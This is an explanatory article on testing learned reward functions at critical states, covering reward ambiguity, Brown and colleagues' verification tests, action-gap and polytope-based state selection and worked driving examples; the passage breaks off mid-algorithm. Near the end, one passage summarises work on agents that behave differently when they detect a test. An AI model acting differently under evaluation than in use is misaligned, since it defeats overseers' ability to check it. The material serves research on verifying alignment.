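# Testing a learned reward function at critical states

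## What the test checks and why it is needed

A learned reward function is a rule, inferred from human data, that an artificial agent uses to score the situations it meets. Engineers train agents on such rules when nobody can write a satisfactory one by hand, as in driving among pedestrians. The learned reward may differ from the intended reward, which expresses what the human cares about, whether or not the human can put it into words. This difference can go unnoticed because the two rewards can agree on everything in the data. Testing at critical states is a way to find the difference before the agent is deployed. A human tester checks the learned reward in a small number of chosen situations and draws a conclusion about the situations they did not test.

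### States, actions and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. Researchers there model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- State, s: the situation at one moment, such as the car's position and whatever stands in the road.
- Action, a: something the agent can do in that state, such as stopping or driving on.
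- Transition, P(s, a, s′): the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- Reward, R(s): the score for being in state s, or R(s, a) where the score also depends on the action.
- Policy, π(a | s): the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.
- Discount factor, γ, at least 0 and below 1: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

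Two further quantities follow from these. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | s₀ = s]

The action value is the same total when the agent first takes a particular action a and only then follows the policy:

Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

V*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the highest value any policy can achieve after taking action a in that state. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q* in each state. Changing the reward changes the Q* values, and sometimes it also changes which action is best.

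### Why many rewards fit the same data

Reward learning runs this reasoning backwards. In inverse reinforcement learning, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it, an expert demonstrates the task and an algorithm searches for the reward parameters that best explain what the expert did. Another common source of data is ranked trajectories. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states that an agent passes through, and a person looks at two of them and picks the better one. The usual model of that choice is

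P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(βR(τ₁)) / [exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂))],

where R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory and β expresses how reliably the person picks the one with the higher sum. The algorithm then looks for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. Many papers restrict the search to linear rewards, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists measurable features of the state and w gives each feature a weight. The restriction is milder than it looks, since the features, as Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, point out, may themselves be the output of a neural network.

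The search has no unique answer. If every state earns zero, every policy is optimal, so the all-zero reward is consistent with any expert. Doubling all rewards doesn't change which actions are best. Neither does adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ(s) can be any number chosen for each state. Along an endless trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every route from the same starting state. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which changes of this sort cannot be detected with each of several kinds of data, even with an infinite amount of it.

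Some of this ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants an optimal policy, because any reward with the same optimal policies as the intended one will do. All the changes just described meet that condition except the all-zero reward. But Skalse and colleagues show that demonstrations by an optimal expert leave the reward almost unconstrained in states the expert never visits. The only constraint is that the reward must not make it attractive to enter those states from the ones the expert does visit. An agent that later starts in an unvisited state, or reaches one by accident, acts on reward values that no evidence supports.

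Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit the data the feasible set. They observe that most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one. The reward ambiguity is the size of the feasible set.

A learned reward can also score well on held-out data and still train a robot that fails. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks. In one task, a robot arm brings food to a person's mouth. The learned reward ranked 97.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, against 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. The robot failed because nearly all the trajectories approached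 the mouth from the front, so the reward came to depend on the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance, and a spoon behind the head scored better than one at the lips. In a second task, scratching an itch, the learned reward was 92.8% accurate, but the robot succeeded about 1% of the time. The held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, so they had the same gaps.

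### The pedestrian with dogs

*REVEALE* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives a simple example of the problem. A self-driving car learns from data in which the driver always stops when a human crosses the street with dogs. Dogs without a human are rare, and none appear in the data. At least four reward functions fit these data: one ignores dogs, one favours stopping for a human with dogs, one favours stopping for a human or a dog, which is what the driver intended, and one favours stopping for anything at all, even a plastic bag.

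For example, let the features be φ = (human, dog), each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The reward for driving on is w·φ, and the reward for stopping is always −1. The intended weights are (−10, −10). The learned weights are (−20, 0), which assign the whole penalty to the human and none to the dog.

| In the road | φ | Driving on, intended reward | Driving on, learned reward | Best action, intended | Best action, learned |
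|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | drive on | drive on |
| Human and dog | (1, 1) | −20 | −20 | stop | stop |
| Human alone | (1, 0) | −10 | −20 | stop | stop |
| Dog alone | (0, 1) | −10 | 0 | stop | drive on |

Only the situations in the top two rows occur in the data, and the two rewards are identical there. Every ranking in the data is therefore equally probable under both, and no number of further examples of the same kind would favour either. Any weights that sum to −20 fit equally well. If the data record only that the driver stopped, and not how strongly the driver preferred stopping, any weights that sum to less than −1 fit.

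Experiments in small worlds are consistent with the arithmetic. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023), a conference version of the work, reports tests that varied the number of ranked trajectories from 2 to 2,048 and measured how well the learned rewards ranked trajectories in changed environments. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 128 trajectories for linear rewards and beyond 1,024 for neural networks. Data from a different source might have helped, but to get data about loose dogs, someone would have had to anticipate them or let the car encounter some.

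In the row for a human alone, the learned reward is wrong by 10 points, but the car still stops. Weights of (−15, −5) would be wrong for both features and still produce the right action in all four rows. The car's behaviour depends on whether each weight is below −1, the reward for stopping. A tester who required the weights to be exactly (−10, −10) would therefore reject many harmless reward functions.

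### What a verification test is

A verification test is a fixed set of questions about chosen states, whose answers decide whether the tester accepts the learned reward. Brown and colleagues give the formal version. They count a policy π as aligned to within ε if

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

with both values computed from the intended reward, so that the agent never forgoes more than ε wherever it starts. The test should be as short as possible while it keeps two error rates below chosen limits: the rate of false passes, in which a misaligned agent gets through, and the rate of false failures, in which the tester turns away an aligned one.

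In the dog example, the tester needs to ask only two questions: what the car would do about a dog alone and about a human alone. If the car would stop in both cases then, ties aside, both weights are below −1. Their sum is below −2, so the car also stops for a human with a dog. On an empty road, driving on carries no penalty, so the car drives. The tester therefore learns what the car does in all four states by checking two. Asking only about the dog would have exposed the weights (−20, 0), but a car with weights (0, −20) would have answered correctly and then run over pedestrians.

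The inference relies on the assumptions that the car chooses the option with the highest reward and that the reward is a weighted sum. If the reward also included a bonus for human and dog together, large enough to outweigh both penalties, the car would still answer both questions correctly, but the conclusion would be false. Brown and colleagues prove that, under assumptions of this kind, short tests can be enough for much larger problems.

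Testing a learned reward is easy to confuse with learning one. A learner tries to find the reward's weights, and an active learner chooses each question to narrow down one particular person's reward. A verification test only has to determine whether the agent is acceptable, and the tester can put the same questions to any number of agents. The test doesn't correct a bad reward unless someone adds a repair step, as Mahmud and colleagues do.

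Another option is to measure the policy's average return, but an average can hide the failures that worry a tester. Suppose the car meets a dog alone once in 10,000 encounters, and it drives on, scoring −10 where stopping would have scored −1. This lowers its average by 0.0009 per encounter, which is too little to notice in a summary statistic. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) reports a milder case among its simulated drivers. One crashed about once in 700 time steps and the other once in 640. These rates suggest similar skill, but the second driver failed in simple traffic situations that the first had learned to handle.

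The remaining alternative is to check every state, which is impractical for anything beyond toy problems. Thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion combinations. But a linear reward over those features has only thirty weights, and Huang and colleagues say that in most states of most tasks the choice of action hardly affects the outcome. Both points suggest that checking a few well-chosen states could reveal much of what checking every state would.

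### Three meanings of "critical"

Which states those are depends on what one means by "critical", and the literature uses the word, or the idea, in three ways.

Huang and colleagues call a state critical if the agent's choice of action matters a great deal there. A car on an empty highway can speed up or slow down a little without much effect, but a car behind a vehicle that slams on its brakes has to brake. They measure how much the choice matters by the action gap, which is how much better the best action is than the average action. They compute the gap from the robot's own learned values, to show people what the robot treats as important. Brown and colleagues compute it from the human's reward, and "critical state" has that sense from here on.

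In their workshop paper, Mahmud and colleagues refer to "critical states identified by the human". A person with wider knowledge of the task, not a formula, decides which states are important enough to be critical, so the quality of the choice depends on that person. In their experiments, they drew the test states from the trajectory data, and in both of their papers they leave the automatic identification of critical states to future work.

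A state can also be critical because the agent's answer there would rule out many wrong rewards. Brown and colleagues build one of their tests on this idea, although they use the name "critical states" only for states with a large action gap. They object to using the gap alone because many states with large gaps are important for the same reason, which makes testing all of them redundant.

The dog example shows how these meanings differ. If each encounter is a single choice with no later consequences, action values equal immediate rewards. With a human and a dog in the road, the intended reward gives −1 for stopping and −20 for driving on. The average is −10.5, so the action gap is 9.5. With a dog alone the gap is 4.5, and on the empty road it is 0.5. A tester who kept only states with a gap above 5 would ask about the human with the dog, where the intended and learned rewards agree, and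 would pass the faulty car. Asking about the dog alone would expose the fault, but that state falls below the cutoff. Whether a human would name it depends on whether they have thought about stray dogs.

Computing the gap from the car's own values would not help much either. Under the learned reward, the gap for a dog alone is only 0.5, so the state would never appear in a display of critical states based on those values, and a viewer would have to notice that it was missing. People seem to find this hard. In a study with 72 participants, Huang and colleagues showed some of them a set of critical states for the video game Pong with an important one left out. These participants did not rate the player as significantly less trustworthy than participants who saw a complete set did, although a visibly wrong action did lower trust.

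### From trust in robots to tests of rewards

In 2018 Huang and colleagues showed people a robot's critical states to help them decide whether to trust and use it, and when to take over from it. In their main study, with 60 participants and a highway simulator, those who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse of two drivers. Participants who had watched an ordinary minute of driving or a random selection of states did not. In 2021 Brown and colleagues proposed "a kind of 'driver's test'" with a definite pass or fail, and tried it in grid worlds and a driving simulator. The 2023 REVEALE workshop paper applied the test to the agent's reward rather than its behaviour. The agent explains its score at each test state, and rejected explanations are used to correct the reward. The five domains were again small. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual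 Trajectories* (2024) shows people an original trajectory and an altered one, with both scores, so that they can guess what the reward responds to. It also notes that there had been few attempts to interpret learned rewards. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot names the features it is uncertain about before a person gives new demonstrations. This was the only condition in the user study that improved the learned reward on average.

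## How few questions can be enough

A tester who knows nothing about the form of a learned reward has to check it state by state, since the score in one state gives no information about the score in another. If the reward is linear in k known features, the only unknowns are its k weights. In a world with 10,000 states and 8 features, the reward has 8 unknown numbers, and it would still have 8 if the world had a million more states with the same features.

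The tester still has to pick states that give different information about the weights. In the dog example k is 2, and the faulty car's reward for driving on with a human and a dog in the road is −20. That answer gives the tester only the sum of the two weights. Asking about another human with another dog gives −20 again. Asking about a dog alone gives 0, which is the dog's weight, and subtraction then gives −20 for the human's. The feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, 1) form a matrix of rank 1, while (1, 1) and (0, 1) form a matrix of rank 2. The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others, and it equals the number of independent facts about w that the answers supply.

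### The shortest acceptable test

Brown and colleagues consider an agent acceptable if, in every state, the value it achieves under the intended reward is within ε of the best possible. They call this ε-value alignment, and exact alignment is the case ε = 0. The faulty car loses 9 by driving on past a lone dog, so it is misaligned for any ε below 9, however rare lone dogs are.

The shortest test is then the solution to an optimisation problem. Minimise the number of questions in T, where T is a subset of the available questions, such that for every policy π in a set Π:

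- if π is not ε-value aligned, Pr(π passes T) ≤ δ_fp;
- if π is ε-value aligned, Pr(π fails T) ≤ δ_fn.

Π contains the policies that the test has to handle, and the two δs limit the chances of a false pass and a false failure for each policy separately. Neither limits the share of accepted agents that are misaligned, because that also depends on the mix of agents tested. If 990 of 1,000 candidates are misaligned and each misaligned one has a 1% chance of passing, about 10 of them will pass, along with at most 10 aligned ones.

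Solving this problem directly is rarely practical, since the tester would have to go through the policies in Π, work out which are aligned and search through combinations of questions. Brown and colleagues narrow Π to get short tests with proofs. They assume the agent is rational, meaning it takes only actions with the highest Q* under its own reward, and that its reward is linear in features it shares with the tester. They start with a tester who can write down the intended reward. A rational agent is exactly aligned if every policy optimal under its learned reward is also optimal under the intended one. The condition has to cover every such policy because an agent with several equally good options may pick any of them.

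### Counting the questions

By Theorem 1 of the same work, exact verification is possible under these assumptions with any of four kinds of question. The number of questions needed varies a good deal from one kind to another.

If the agent can report its weights, one question is enough, counting a list of k numbers as a single answer. Brown and colleagues regard this case as mainly theoretical. It is less theoretical when engineers are testing a learned reward on their own computer, because they can read the weights from a file. One question is also enough for a linear reward in Mahmud and colleagues' work, because they use the reward's gradient as an explanation, and that gradient is the whole weight vector w at every state.

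If the agent can only report its reward in a state, the tester needs answers from enough states to solve a system of linear equations for w. The number required is the rank of the feature matrix, which has one row φ(s) for each state. This rank is never more than k, and it is less than k when some feature is always a weighted sum of others. For example, if every dog wore a collar and nothing else did, the tester could drop either "dog" or "collar" without changing the verdict on any policy. But the tester has to compute the rank over every state the agent may meet. In the car's training data, humans and dogs always appear together, so they also look like one feature. A tester who computed the rank from those data would ask only one question and miss the fault.

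If the answers are noisy, the tester needs to ask more questions so that linear regression can average out the errors. The choice of states also affects how much each error changes the estimated weights. Suppose two test states have the feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0.9). These vectors are linearly independent, but the states' rewards differ by only a tenth of the second weight, so an error of 1 in either answer moves the estimate of that weight by 10.

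An agent may instead report its values, meaning V* and Q* under its own reward. The reward then follows from

R′(s) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[V*(s′)],

where R′ is the learned reward and s′ is the next state. To compute the expectation, the tester needs the value of every state that could follow. If an action can lead to at most d_max different states, each reward takes up to d_max + 1 questions, and the whole test takes at most k(d_max + 1).

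The last kind of question asks which of two trajectories the agent prefers. Each answer gives an inequality on the weights instead of an equation, so no fixed number of answers determines w. Brown and colleagues rely on an earlier result that random inequalities of this kind shrink the set of remaining weight vectors exponentially fast, so a logarithmic number of them gives a good approximation. The guarantee is exact only if every weight vector that satisfies all the inequalities in the test is aligned. Random preferences get closer to meeting that condition but may not meet it, so a tester who wants certainty has to choose the pairs deliberately.

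| What the agent can report | Most questions needed | With 10,000 states, 8 features and up to 4 next states |
|---|---|---|
| All its weights at once | 1 | 1 |
| Its reward in a state | k | 8 |
| Its values | k(d_max + 1) | 40 |
| Its preference between two trajectories | no fixed number | depends on the pairs |
| Its reward in a state, with no known features | number of states | 10,000 |

### From the weights to a verdict

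Brown and colleagues derive a set of inequalities that a tester who has the learned weights can use to check any number of agents. The tester computes the inequalities once, from the intended reward. Comparing the learned weights directly with the intended ones would be too strict, since many different weights produce the same behaviour. Planning each agent's best policy under its own reward and evaluating that policy would also work, but the tester would have to repeat the calculation for every agent.

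The derivation starts from the fact that action values are linear in the weights whenever rewards are. Let π* be an optimal policy under the intended reward, and let μ(s, a) be the discounted sum of features that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π* from then on:

μ(s, a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a].

The value of that action is w·μ(s, a). If a is optimal in state s under the intended reward and b is not, the intended weights must give a the higher value. The test applies the same requirement to the learned weights w′:

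w′·[μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)] > 0

for every state s, every optimal action a and every suboptimal action b. Each inequality divides the space of weight vectors with a flat boundary and keeps one side. The region left after all the cuts is the aligned reward polytope.

Any weight vector in this region belongs to an aligned agent. Suppose w′ satisfies all the inequalities. Then no departure from π* at any state would improve on it under the learned reward, so by a standard theorem about policy improvement, π* is optimal under the learned reward too. The values computed by following π* are therefore the learned reward's Q* values, and the inequalities imply that every action that is suboptimal for the human has a strictly lower Q* than the optimal ones. A rational agent never takes such an action, so everything it does is optimal under the intended reward.

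The proof requires strict inequalities. If they allowed equality, they would describe the set of all rewards under which π* is optimal, which researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew how to compute. That set includes the all-zero reward for any π*, because it turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0, even though it makes every policy optimal. Some nonzero rewards also lie on the boundary. For a car with a dog weight of exactly −1, stopping for a lone dog and running it over are both optimal.

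A strict test can fail an aligned agent when the human is indifferent between optimal actions. Suppose three actions have intended rewards of 5, 5 and 1, with no later consequences, and the learned rewards are 5, 0 and 1. The agent always takes the first action, which is optimal for the human. But the second action is also optimal, and the learned reward ranks it below the third, so the agent fails the test. The inequalities are sufficient but not necessary for alignment, so a tester who uses them accepts some false failures in order to rule out false passes.

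For the car, each choice ends the matter, so μ is just the features of that choice. With the reward for stopping fixed at −1, the table of four situations gives these conditions:

- Human and dog: w_human + w_dog < −1.
- Human alone: w_human < −1.
- Dog alone: w_dog < −1.
- Empty road: 0 > −1, which holds for any weights.

The faulty car's weights, (−20, 0), violate the condition for a dog alone.

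The condition for a human and a dog together is redundant. In a problem with 10,000 states, four actions and one optimal action per state, there are 30,000 inequalities, and most of them may be redundant in the same way. Brown and colleagues remove them by linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. They need only one pass through the list. For each inequality, they find the highest value that its left-hand side can reach under the remaining ones, and discard the inequality if that value still respects its limit. In the example, the highest w_human + w_dog under the two single-feature conditions is −2, which is below −1, so they discard the combined condition. Without the dog condition, w_dog could rise without limit as long as w_human fell to compensate, so they keep that condition.

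In one grid world, an agent moves over white cells worth −1 and blue water cells worth −50 towards a green cell worth 50. Removing the redundant inequalities leaves only two preference questions, which are enough to verify any rational agent whose reward is defined over these three features. One checks that the agent would rather reach the green cell than visit more white cells, and the other that it would rather cross white cells than water. In a series of random grid worlds, neither the weight-based nor the preference-based tests passed any misaligned agents. This is expected from the proof, because the simulated agents were built to meet its assumptions.

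The tester asks fewer questions but has to do other work first. They need to know how actions lead to states, solve for the best policy under the intended reward, and compute μ for every state.

### Verifying many environments with two

Because μ depends on how actions lead to states, the polytope for one road network may not be right for another. A tester with a finite list of environments can require the learned weights to lie in the polytope for each. Theorem 2 of Brown and colleagues states that two test environments are enough to verify ε-value alignment across the infinite family of environments with the same states and intended reward, even if the actions, transitions and discount factor differ. The theorem doesn't require the reward to be linear.

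The tester rescales the intended reward so that the worst state, s_min, scores 0 and the best, s_max, scores 1. In every other state, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that moves it permanently to s_max with probability α or to s_min with probability 1 − α. A rational agent stays if its reward for the state is higher than the average reward of the gamble, and gambles if it is lower. The tester can therefore tell from the choice whether the agent's reward for that state is above or below α.

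The tester knows each state's intended reward, so two gambles per state can bracket the agent's reward. Let t = ε(1 − γ)/2 be the tolerance. In one environment, α is the intended reward minus t, and the agent should stay in every state. In the other, α is the intended reward plus t, and the agent should gamble in every state. The tester limits α to the range from 0 to 1 where necessary. If the agent chooses correctly in both environments, its own reward, rescaled in the same way, is within t of the intended reward in every state.

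If the learned reward is wrong by at most the tolerance t at every step, the errors add up to at most t/(1 − γ) = ε/2 over a discounted future. The learned reward can therefore understate the value of the human's best policy by at most ε/2 and overstate the value of the agent's own policy by at most ε/2. So the agent loses at most ε by choosing its own policy over the human's best one.

If γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, a tenth of the highest total that the rescaled reward allows, then t = 0.05. For a state with an intended reward of 0.6, the gambles have α = 0.55 and α = 0.65. An agent that scores the state at 0.62 stays in the first case and gambles in the second, so it passes. An agent that scores it at 0.68 stays both times and fails. If this were its only error, it could lose at most 0.08/(1 − 0.9) = 0.8 in any environment, which is within the limit of 1, so this would be a false failure. Because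 t also depends on γ, a tester who wants to cover several discount factors has to set t for the largest.

The proof doesn't cover agents whose reward is the same in every state, because it rescales the reward by dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest values, which is zero for these agents. Such an agent is indifferent between staying and gambling everywhere, so it may happen to give the right answers and then do anything in another environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no amount of optimal behaviour can rule out a constant reward, and they exclude the case from their definition of success. Theorem 2 needs the same exclusion but doesn't state it.

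The gamble comes from Amin and Singh, who used it to find an unknown reward. Their method finds the best state by comparing states in pairs, halving the candidates in each new environment, and finds the worst the same way. It then narrows down α for all the other states at once by repeated halving. The number of environments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the precision. For 10,000 states and a precision of 0.05, the method needs about 14 environments for the best state, 14 for the worst and 5 for the remaining rewards. Verification takes two because the tester already knows which reward to look for and only has to check just above and just below it.

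But with each of those two questions, the tester sees the agent's whole policy for one environment, which means 9,998 choices in a world of 10,000 states. If the tester had to ask about each choice separately, the test would take nearly 20,000 questions, compared with 8 reward questions for a linear reward with 8 features.

The tester also needs complete freedom to design environments, including ones in which a car can jump from an empty road to the best or worst situation in its world with a probability the tester chooses. Amin and Singh call this much control unrealistic and also study an experimenter who can only put up walls in a maze. Even this limited control helps. An agent that always takes the shortest path to cell x might care only about x, or might also get something from a cell y along the way. If the agent goes to y in a maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4,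 then y has value for it. In their simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, where the largest reward was 10, the best estimate from any single maze was still wrong by more than 5, on average, for at least one cell. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, and notes that the ambiguity persists in a single environment even when a human works alongside the agent and can correct it.

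### Why sampled actions give no certainty

Often the tester cannot see an agent's whole policy and can only observe its actions in chosen states. Brown and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the agent, no finite number of such observations can verify exact alignment, even in a world with finitely many states and actions. Their proof uses an agent that acts at random. If one of two actions is optimal, this agent picks it ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024. The probability shrinks with every further observation but never reaches zero, so a misaligned agent always has some chance of passing.

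A tester who accepts a small risk of a false pass can still make progress, but needs many observations. An agent that errs 1% of the time in a particular state has a 37% chance of passing 100 observations there, and the tester needs about 300 to bring that chance below 5%. If any of 10,000 states could be the faulty one, observing each of them 300 times takes 3 million observations. A tester who can read the probability of each action needs to look at each state only once to see whether the agent ever takes a suboptimal action there.

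If we assume that the agent is rational and has a linear reward, each observed action is more informative, because it constrains weights that also apply in other states. But the tester still can't be certain, because the car with a dog weight of exactly −1 is rational and may stop for the dog every time the tester is watching. Brown and colleagues therefore use approximate tests at selected states for agents that reveal only their actions.

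### How much rests on the assumptions

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the learned and intended rewards are linear in the same features. They defend linearity by pointing out that a neural network can supply the features. This makes the assumption easy to satisfy but makes the test harder to carry out. If the network supplies 512 features, the tester may need 512 reward questions and must express the intended reward as weights on those features, few of which are likely to mean anything to a person.

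A test with exactly k reward questions can't check whether the reward is linear either, because k independent answers always fit some set of weights. If a car with weights (−10, −10) also had a bonus of 25 for a human and a dog together, a third question about the pair would return +5 instead of the predicted −20. Asking a few questions beyond k is an easy precaution, but it reveals only the departures from linearity that affect the extra states.

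The tester and the robot must also use the same features. Suppose a car gets 15 extra points for driving on in the rain. A tester who doesn't know about this feature asks all the questions on a dry day, recovers (−10, −10) and passes the car. In the rain, the car scores +5 for driving on past a lone dog and −1 for stopping. Brown and colleagues respond to the general worry about mismatched features by saying that robots can now detect when their features fail to explain what a human tells them, and can ask for the missing ones. That deals with features the human has and the robot lacks, but in the rain example the robot has the additional feature, so its features would explain everything the tester says.

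They also reply that a test may be useful even if the features match only roughly. They support this with a pilot study in a driving simulator with real human preferences, in which the test classified 72% of rewards correctly. They supplied the preferences themselves and chose a set with roughly equal numbers of aligned and misaligned rewards, so guessing would give about 50%. The result is encouraging but far below the perfect accuracy of the exact tests.

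Mahmud and colleagues object that tests of this kind can check only situations that occur during training and cannot verify an agent in novel ones. This seems too strong as a general claim. If the reward is linear in known features, its weights determine the score of a lone dog even if none appeared in training, and a tester who can describe that state can include it when constructing the polytope. The objection does hold for a tester who derives the inequalities only from the training environment, and for any feature that nobody thought to include.

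A tester who has verified the weights must also assume that the agent is rational to conclude that it will behave well, because a trained policy may pursue its reward imperfectly. Setting ε above zero leaves some room for imperfect agents, and Brown and colleagues list weaker rationality assumptions as future work.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) drops the assumption that an agent pursues one fixed reward everywhere. Its agents may respond to any signal that correlates with being under test, such as a particular phrase at the start of a prompt. Santos-Grueiro proves that if two such agents behave identically in every tested interaction and differently elsewhere, no test of behaviour can tell them apart. Most of this conclusion restates the premise. The result is useful mainly for showing how much the rationality and linearity assumptions contribute, because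 a car with a single set of weights cannot stop for dogs only on the test track. Santos-Grueiro also shows that if the agent's observations carry I nats of information about whether it is being tested, the probability of any action can differ between test and use by at most √(2I). With I = 0.01, this is 14 percentage points. A tester can therefore limit how far the agent's behaviour can diverge by making the test resemble ordinary use.

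All the proofs assume that the intended reward is correct, but people may confuse what they want with what leads to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which a person judges states by their value, which includes the future rewards they make possible, rather than by their reward alone. A reward learned from those judgements leads to severe misalignment, and in this example even slight confusion can cause it. A tester who made the same mistake when writing down the intended reward would build the wrong polytope, and would then pass agents that share the mistake and fail agents that don't.

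*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) replaces the single true reward with a population of requirements, each with its own error measure, distribution of examples and threshold. Its framework, Aligned-PAC, gives conditions under which one model will satisfy unchecked requirements from that population. The tester has to find a population that represents what people want, and the framework doesn't settle whether a given population does.

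## Choosing the states

A tester who can read an agent's weights doesn't need to choose states, and one who can ask for its rewards can use any k states with independent features. The choice of states matters much more when the tester can observe only the agent's actions, as is the case with many agents. An action in one state gives a few inequalities on the weights, and in most states these already follow from the agent's earlier actions.

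Brown and colleagues propose three ways to choose states for such agents. The tester can use every state with a large action gap, one state for each inequality that bounds the aligned reward polytope, or the states along a few informative trajectories. All three require the tester to have written down the intended reward, because the tester computes the optimal actions from it. A tester who has done that could train a new agent on the intended reward, so the methods are useful mainly for checking agents that someone else built. A tester who can't write the reward down has to pick states by judgement or with an algorithm that uses the agent's own values.

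An agent passes each of the three tests if its action in every selected state is optimal under the intended reward. A rational agent that is exactly aligned always acts optimally, so it will pass as long as the tester accepts any optimal action. However, a misaligned agent can also pass.

### States with a large action gap

The tester first solves for the best policy under the intended reward, then computes the action gap in every state and keeps the states where it exceeds a threshold t:

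V*(s) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q*(s, a) > t,

where |A| is the number of available actions. V*(s) is the value of the best action, and the second term is the average over all actions. The computation is cheap once the tester has the Q* values. The expensive part is the test itself, because it contains one question for every state above the threshold, and nothing limits how many there are.

The threshold t should be set relative to the scale of the reward, because doubling the intended reward doubles every action gap without changing any decision. Because the gap averages over all actions, it is large where acting at random would lose a lot of reward, but it can fall below t in a state where only one of many actions is disastrous. Suppose a car has 200 possible steering angles, and one of them causes a crash that loses 50 points while the rest are equally good. The action gap is 50/200 = 0.25. If 199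 of the angles cause the crash and only one avoids it, the gap is 49.75.

A bigger problem is that the selected states may all test the same thing. For example, a robot's intended reward might be +50 for the goal, −1 for each white cell and −50 for water. The robot faces 42 states and makes one choice in each, with no later consequences.

| Number of states | Choice | Intended values | Action gap |
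|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | a white cell or water | −1 or −50 | 24.5 |
| 1 | the goal or a white cell | 50 or −1 | 25.5 |
| 1 | two white cells or three | −2 or −3 | 0.5 |

A threshold of 10 selects 41 states. Suppose the robot has learned the right weights for the goal and water but values white cells at +1. It prefers white cells to water and the goal to white cells, so it answers all 41 questions correctly and passes. It makes its only mistake in the remaining state, where it crosses three white cells instead of two. Lowering the threshold below 0.5 would catch the mistake, but the tester would then have to check every state.

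The mistake loses one point here, and a tester with a tolerance of ε = 1 could reasonably ignore it. In a longer task, the same weight can do much more damage even if the action gap is small at every nearby state. Suppose the robot stands next to the goal and can either enter it, which ends the task, or wait on a white cell for another step. With γ = 0.99, waiting once and then entering is worth −1 + 0.99 × 50 = 48.5 by the intended reward. Entering at once is worth 50, so the action gap is 0.75. But the faulty robot values waiting forever at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so it never enters, and by the intended reward it collects −100 instead of 50.

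The gap is small because Q* measures the reward lost by taking one wrong action and then behaving perfectly, but a robot with a wrong reward repeats the mistake at the next step.

### One state for each inequality

The second method, ARP-bb ("aligned reward polytope, black box"), avoids the redundancy. It is called "black box" because the tester sees only the agent's actions. The tester computes the inequalities that define the polytope, removes the redundant ones by linear programming, and asks the agent what it would do in the states that produced the remaining inequalities.

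In the example with 42 states, the inequalities are:

- w_white > w_water, which comes from forty states.
- w_goal > w_white, which comes from one state.
- 2w_white > 3w_white, or simply w_white < 0, which comes from the state with the smallest gap.

None of the three inequalities follows from the other two, so the tester asks one question for each. The robot that values white cells at +1 gets the last question wrong. Because the tester chose the questions for what they reveal about the weights, three are enough to expose a fault that 41 missed. The tester would still need only three if 4,000 states offered a choice between white cells and water.

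ARP-bb requires more computation than the action-gap method because the tester needs the expected features μ(s, a) for every state and action, and has to solve a linear program for each inequality. ARP-bb is also only approximate, although in the example, choices have no later consequences, so a correct action implies that the robot's weights satisfy the inequality, apart from ties. A robot that values white cells at exactly 0 is indifferent between two and three of them, so it has an even chance of choosing correctly.

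In longer tasks, a robot can choose the correct action even though its weights violate the inequality. Suppose a robot must reach a goal by routes that differ only in how many white cells they cross, and ignore discounting. The right road crosses three white cells, and the left road leads to a fork where one branch crosses one and the other crosses five. The human would go left and take the one-cell branch. The inequality is w_white > 3w_white at the start and w_white > 5w_white at the fork. Both reduce to w_white < 0, so the tester drops one of them as redundant.

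A robot that values white cells at +1 also goes left, but to reach the long branch. It passes if the tester dropped the question about the fork, but fails if they dropped the one about the start. The inequality at the start compares the two roads assuming that the robot will continue as the human would, which this robot won't. Brown and colleagues accept the risk of errors like this so that they can ask fewer questions and do less computation.

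### Informative trajectories

Following the robot past its first decision would have exposed the fault. The third method does this by testing the states along whole trajectories. It uses set cover optimal teaching (SCOT), an algorithm that Brown and Niekum (2018) originally designed, in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, to find the smallest set of demonstrations from which a learner could work out a reward that produces the teacher's behaviour.

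The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the optimal policy under the intended reward and the inequalities that follow from it, and remove the redundant ones.
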